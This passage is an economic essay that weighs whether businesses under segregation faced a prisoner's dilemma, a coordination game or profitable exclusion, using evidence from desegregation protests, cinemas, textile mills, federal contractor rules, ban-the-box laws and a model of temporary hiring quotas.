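| A store that desegregates alone | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Its segregated rival | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |

Without protests, segregation is better for each store and for both together. When protests impose a cost of 1.5, each store still does better by staying segregated, whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if both desegregated, so the protests have created a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 2.5 the stores are in a coordination game, and at 3.5 each would desegregate even if the other did not.

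Some of what happened next fits the second column. According to Wright, national chains came to see local desegregation agreements as a lesser evil only after protests had cost them a lot of money. By November 1963 voluntary progress had almost stopped. A Justice Department memo described a "curious patchwork pattern", with most lunch counters and theatres integrated, but not restaurants or drive-ins. Businesses that had desegregated thought this was unfair, and existing agreements were at risk of collapse. Atlanta's mayor, Ivan Allen, recalled years of meetings with hotel and restaurant owners who split "in every direction" whatever they agreed.

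National drug and variety store chains then told the administration privately that limited desegregation could put the firms that complied at a competitive disadvantage. When the House of Representatives debated Title II, businesses mounted almost no organized opposition. Firms in a prisoner's dilemma would want a law that binds their competitors as well as themselves, but so would firms in a coordination game if they doubted that their competitors would keep an agreement.

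Merchants' fear of losing white customers was largely mistaken. By the summer of 1963, merchants in most large Southern cities had settled with the protesters. They found that white customers reacted much more mildly than expected and that desegregation was good for business. If a merchant would have gained by desegregating even while his rivals stayed segregated, he was wrong to think he faced a prisoner's dilemma. Wright's evidence doesn't settle whether this was the case, because most of these stores desegregated as part of a local agreement, not alone.

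Enforcement mattered too. Civil rights groups began testing compliance within minutes of President Johnson signing the Act, and the Justice Department brought 93 cases in the first three years. Resistance was strongest in small towns and rural areas that had seen no protests, where owners were still in the situation shown in the table's first column.

Segregation didn't return as enforcement wound down in the 1970s. Title II remained law, so this isn't a clean test of what would happen without it. However, Wright cites the legal scholar Joseph Singer, who argues that Title II probably doesn't cover many ordinary shops, although most Americans assume it does. Those shops don't exclude black customers either. Their owners may think the law covers them too, but a general belief that exclusion is wrong and illegal can also mean that customers no longer reward it.

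### Cinemas and hotels

Customers sometimes reacted strongly. The economists Ricard Gil and Justin Marion studied cinemas in Washington, D.C., whose owners segregated by choice. The city had banned this in the 1870s but did not enforce the ban until the Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that it must. According to Smith School of Business' *Why The Stain of Segregation Was So Hard to Remove*, Gil and Marion compared the Washington cinemas' weekly revenues with those of cinemas showing similar films in 25 other cities.

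After the ruling, revenues in Washington fell by about 10% relative to the other cities. Black customers could now buy tickets too, so the share of white customers who stopped going was probably larger than that, and Gil estimates it at 20% to 30%. Films with black actors also earned about 11% less, and cinemas showed them for fewer weeks in cities where opinion polls found more racial prejudice.

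The ruling bound every cinema in the city, so white customers couldn't switch to a segregated one nearby. If the cinemas had been in a prisoner's dilemma, they should have gained from such a rule. They lost revenue instead, which suggests that segregation had been profitable for them as a group, as in the first column of the table. Some customers may have gone to cinemas outside the District, and a short-term loss might have faded as people got used to the change. Even so, Wright's finding that desegregation was good for business shouldn't be taken as a general law.

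*Competition and Discrimination in Public Accommodations* (Cook, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examines what happened when businesses lost white customers for a reason unrelated to race. It counts the hotels, restaurants and other businesses listed between 1939 and 1955 in the *Green Book*, a directory for black travellers. Counties where more white men became casualties in the Second World War later had more of these businesses, about 1.4 more for every 100 casualties. Among hotels, a 1% rise in the ratio of black to white customers raised the ratio of hotels that served everyone to hotels that didn't by about 2%.

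Owners responded to profit. Cook and colleagues give the example of a Havana hotel that began as integrated but had segregated by 1947 to attract white American tourists. In their model, owners have no prejudice, but some white customers will leave a hotel that admits black guests. Some hotels then do best by excluding black guests and others by serving everyone. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, exclusion would be the better choice for every hotel.

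The response was also far too small to end segregation. Cook and colleagues conclude, extrapolating from their estimates, that it would have taken several world wars to get even a quarter of the businesses in an area to serve everyone. They see this as evidence that federal law was necessary. But the calculation treats customers' attitudes as fixed, and the merchants Wright describes found those attitudes less rigid than they had thought.

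### Textile mills and the 1964 Act

The evidence on lunch counters and cinemas doesn't automatically apply to jobs. An owner who admits black customers gains their spending, while one who hires black workers gains their labour and may face objections from white workers.

Textiles was the South's largest industry, and its mills had kept black workers away from the machines since the Civil War. In *Determining the Impact of Federal Antidiscrimination Policy*, Heckman and Payner (1989) traced the industry's workforce in South Carolina, where firms reported employment by race every year. The black share of textile jobs stayed low and almost constant from 1910 through two world wars, the Depression and several booms. It suddenly began to rise in 1965, the year Title VII took effect and President Johnson ordered government contractors not to discriminate.

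Heckman and Payner tested other explanations for the timing:

- **Workers leaving farms.** Black farm employment in the state fell by 60,000 in the 1950s, but black employment in manufacturing rose by only 1,200. In the 1960s most of the black workers who left farming were men, while most of those who entered manufacturing were women.
- **Better schooling.** Black workers' education had been catching up steadily for decades, so it can't easily explain a sudden break.
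- **A shortage of labour.** The 1960s boom left mills short of white workers. This is the hardest explanation to dismiss, but earlier shortages had hardly changed the black share. Wright adds that the change came at almost the same time in all the state's textile counties, whatever their local conditions.

They conclude that federal policy contributed significantly. Mills sold much of their output to the government, which briefly withdrew contracts from three large companies in 1968 for breaking the rules.

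Mill owners don't seem to have thought they were in a prisoner's dilemma. If they had, they would have had reason to ask for the law, as the drug store chains did. Wright found that textile managers did not speak in favour of Title VII and declined to take part in the new Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 1967 hearings in Charlotte. Many of them expected black workers to harm productivity. When they hired some, the usual result was "no discernible difference in productivity". By 1969 nearly all the large companies were publicly promising colour-blind hiring.

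The industry's geography also weakens the case for a prisoner's dilemma. Heckman and Payner note that isolated mills faced little competition for workers, so a mill that trained black workers would have kept most of the benefit, as a town's only employer would.

Two other explanations fit better. Managers may have been wrong about black workers and had no reason to find out until the law forced them to. Or they may have wanted to hire black workers but feared how white employees and neighbours would react. Heckman and Payner mention the possibility that the law gave employers "an excuse for doing what they wanted to do anyway". An excuse helps only if someone would otherwise punish the employer, as in the boycott models. A mill owner who could blame Washington no longer looked disloyal, so the law could weaken the punishment without acting directly against the people who inflicted it.

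In industries that came to South Carolina after 1945, by contrast, Heckman and Payner found little sign that federal policy affected black employment. They attribute its growth there to the market and to the supply of workers. This supports the free-market argument that new firms can avoid an old pattern of exclusion. But the textile mills had excluded black workers for decades, so change through new firms may be slow.

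Some employers changed less willingly than the large mills. On the day Title VII took effect, the power company Duke Power introduced a test for black janitors who wanted to move into departments that had been all white. The best-paid janitor earned $1.645 an hour, less than the $1.875 earned by the lowest-paid white worker. The janitors sued, and in 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that a test that disadvantages a minority can be illegal regardless of the employer's intent if it is unrelated to the job. If Duke Power had only been waiting for its competitors to change, or for an excuse to change itself, it would not have needed such a test.

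### When enforcement weakened

The federal government cut back enforcement after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. The Commission filed half as many lawsuits and stopped bringing class actions. If Southern employers had been hiring fairly only because of federal pressure, exclusion should have started to return.

Wright shows that the black share of skilled blue-collar jobs in the South began to grow again after 1982, and the share of white-collar jobs kept rising through the 1990s. More than 1.5 million black Americans moved to the South from other regions between 1980 and 2010. Business groups successfully opposed the Reagan administration's proposal in the mid-1980s to dismantle affirmative action.

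This counts against both a prisoner's dilemma and strong prejudice among employers, and fits a coordination failure or a mistake that experience had corrected. But Title VII was still law, and workers could still sue. Southern cities were also growing, and black managers by then did some of the hiring and tended to attract and choose black applicants. Outside the South, black workers' progress slowed after 1980, so the Southern pattern wasn't universal, though Wright doesn't attribute most of that slowdown to weaker enforcement.

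Donohue similarly concludes that Title VII helped black workers in its first decade, while later efforts to strengthen it achieved less. One would expect diminishing returns if the original law had moved employers from a bad equilibrium to a better one, but also if it had dealt with the most obvious cases first.

### Firms that stopped being federal contractors

Firms that were subject to a rule for only a few years provide a sharper test. In 1965, President Johnson issued Executive Order 11246, which required firms with large federal contracts to make a "good faith" effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of qualified local workers. A firm that lost its contracts no longer had to do this, although Title VII still barred it from discriminating.

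Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, followed workplaces whose firms gained and lost contracts between 1978 and 2004. Before the first contract, the black share of employees showed no trend. The share rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the five years after the first contract, and by another 0.8 points in the five years after the last one.

An employer who had complied reluctantly should have let the black share of its workforce fall after losing its contract. Miller doubts that these firms were hoping to win another contract, because a higher black share did not help firms get their first one, and the gains lasted no better at former contractors that later won another than at those that didn't. The share also rose both at workplaces that grew after losing a contract and at those that shrank.

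Better training among black workers can't explain much of this, since a rule that affects one firm at a time hardly changes the prospects of workers across the area. Miller thinks the rule made firms invest in better ways of assessing applicants, such as personnel specialists, job tests and links with schools. Firms had already paid for these when the rule lapsed, so they kept using them. Miller can't rule out that employers also revised their beliefs about black workers, or that black employees attracted other black workers.

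If firms kept these methods by choice, they presumably found them profitable to keep, but adopting them without the rule may still have been unprofitable. Suppose a better hiring system costs a firm 20 to set up, then brings in 2 a year and costs 0.5 a year to run. At an interest rate of 10%, a gain of 1.5 a year forever is worth 15, so the firm won't spend the 20. But once a rule has made the firm spend it, the firm would lose 1.5 a year by going back.

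The rule in this example costs the firm 5. Suppose competitors gain more than 5 because the firm gives inexperienced people a start, and the same is true of every firm. Then firms are in a prisoner's dilemma over setting up the system but not over keeping it, and a temporary rule would solve the dilemma permanently. Miller's data don't show whether competitors gained anything.

In the 1970s, courts imposed racial hiring quotas on some police departments, with slightly different results. Miller reports that after those quotas ended, the black share of officers stopped growing but did not fall. Hiring quotas may do less than a broader obligation to change how an employer finds and assesses people.

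The contractor rule seems to have stopped working. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022) used a method based on Miller's and found that between 2000 and 2014, winning a contract had no effect on the hiring or employment share of any minority group. Even random audits made no difference, which suggests that enforcement was weak. This doesn't contradict Miller's result for earlier contractors, but it means that his result depends on employers taking the rule seriously.

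### The repeal of 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 on 21 January 2025. Three days later the acting secretary of labor ordered the department to stop enforcing it, according to Haynes Boone's *President Trump Rescinds 60 Year Old Executive Order 11246*. In August 2026 the department published a rule removing the order's regulations, according to Duane Morris' *OFCCP Finalizes Three Rules Resetting Federal Contractor Affirmative Action Requirements* (2026). Clark Hill's *Federal Contractors Gain Some Compliance Relief as DOL Eliminates EO 11246 Regulations* adds that the rule took effect on 26 October and left state and local requirements in place.

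In principle, this repeats Miller's test for every contractor at once. But if the rule had already stopped affecting hiring by 2014, repealing it should change little. A fall in black employment would also be hard to interpret. The order that revoked the old rule attacked diversity programmes as illegal preferences, so a contractor that now hires fewer black workers may be responding to new government pressure rather than returning to what it finds most profitable.

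The evidence so far is indirect. Kastenbaum (2026), in *Job pipelines for Black and Latino students 'dry up'*, reports that programmes leading these students to jobs have been shrinking, but this has happened in a difficult job market and after a Supreme Court decision on college admissions. Rosa (2026), in *After Affirmative Action Ends, Minority- and Women-Owned Contractors Face an Uphill Battle*, studied earlier state bans on affirmative action, but looked at who wins business rather than whom firms hire. After the bans, contractors run by women and minorities became smaller than other contractors and fewer entered the market, but they were no more likely to close.

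A later study may lack the data Miller relied on, which came from the reports that large employers must send to the government each year on the race and sex of their workers. Hill (2026) reports in *EEOC Race And Sex Reporting Almost A Wrap Thanks To Trump's Administration* that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted in July 2026 to eliminate that requirement. The proposal was open for public comment until 24 August, according to Morrissette (2026) in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, an article opposing it.

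### Hiding criminal records

Some rules limit what employers can know instead of whom they can hire. Many American states and cities have stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, a policy known as "ban the box". Some large companies have also dropped the question. The policy's supporters want to help people with records, who are disproportionately black. But an employer who can't see an applicant's record may guess it from the applicant's race.

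Suppose 10% of white applicants and 30% of black applicants have criminal records. An employer believes he gains 1 by hiring someone without a record and loses 4 by hiring someone with one. If he can ask about records, he hires everyone without one. If he can't, he expects to gain 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 from each white applicant and lose 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 from each black applicant, so he hires all the white applicants, including those with records, and none of the black ones.

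Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen found evidence that employers respond to bans with statistical discrimination. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after bans took effect there, and found that employers favoured white applicants more strongly afterwards. The effect should be smaller than in the example, because most bans only postpone the question, often until the employer has made a conditional offer.

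The employer's profit in the example also falls, from 0.9 to 0.5 per white applicant and from 0.7 to 0 per black applicant, so every employer would prefer to be allowed to ask the question again. Employers exclude black applicants after the ban because it took away better information. This isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because no employer's decision affects another's profit. If the law against racial discrimination were also effective, and four-fifths of applicants were white, the employer would expect to gain 0.30 from an applicant of unknown race and would hire everyone.

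*Ban The Box?* (Patty and Penn, 2022) shows that a ban can also help employers when applicants can choose whether to acquire skills. In the model, people with records are less likely to be able to afford training, and a test sometimes gives an unclear result. An employer who knows that an applicant has no record is tempted to hire him after an unclear result. Applicants who foresee this have less reason to train. If the employer can't tell who has a record, he may be stricter with everyone, so more applicants train.

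Patty and Penn find that a ban can benefit both employers and workers, harm both, or help either at the other's expense, depending on the numbers. They don't claim to know which case is most common. The model's two groups are people with and without records, so it isn't directly about race.

### A temporary rule for first jobs

*A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) proposes a rule that applies only when people start their careers. Firms must fill entry-level skilled jobs with the same proportion of each group. Firms can then choose whom to hire for permanent jobs based on each worker's own record. The groups have the same abilities, but members of a group with few successful workers find it more expensive to acquire skills.

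For example, suppose ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a skilled job is worth 50 to a worker. Training to the usual standard costs 100 minus a worker's ability in group W and 120 minus his ability in group B. If firms apply the same standard to everyone, W workers train if their ability is at least 50 and B workers only if theirs is at least 70. Firms hire 50% of group W and 30% of group B. Because fewer B workers succeed, the next generation in group B faces the same higher costs, even though no employer has treated workers differently by group.

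If group W makes up four-fifths of workers, firms hire 46% of workers overall. The rule makes them hire 46% of each group, which means everyone with an ability of at least 54. To do this, they ask for less training from group B and slightly more from group W. As more B workers succeed, training becomes cheaper for the next generation, and firms can gradually raise the standard for group B. Hu and Chen prove that in their model the groups end up equal, and that firms would then hire equal proportions without the rule.

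A quota could weaken the incentive to train in Coate and Loury's model, where getting the job was a worker's only reward. In Hu and Chen's model, workers must still perform well in their first job to get a permanent one. This difference depends on whether later employers can see how well workers did in the first job.

Hu and Chen also argue that the final outcome is better for group B and no worse for group W, but only if firms' demand for skilled workers is so large that hiring more of them doesn't lower wages. An earlier version, *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* (2017), made the claim without this condition. If wages fall, skilled W workers lose, as the favoured group did under equal treatment in Moro and Norman's model.

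Some W workers may lose even if wages don't fall. In the example, workers with ability between 50 and 54 would have got a first job without the rule. Hu and Chen reply that these workers wouldn't have reached a permanent skilled job anyway, but they still lose the first job. The comparison also covers only the final outcome. Until the groups become equal, firms have to hire some people with less training than they would have chosen, and nothing in the model compensates the firms.
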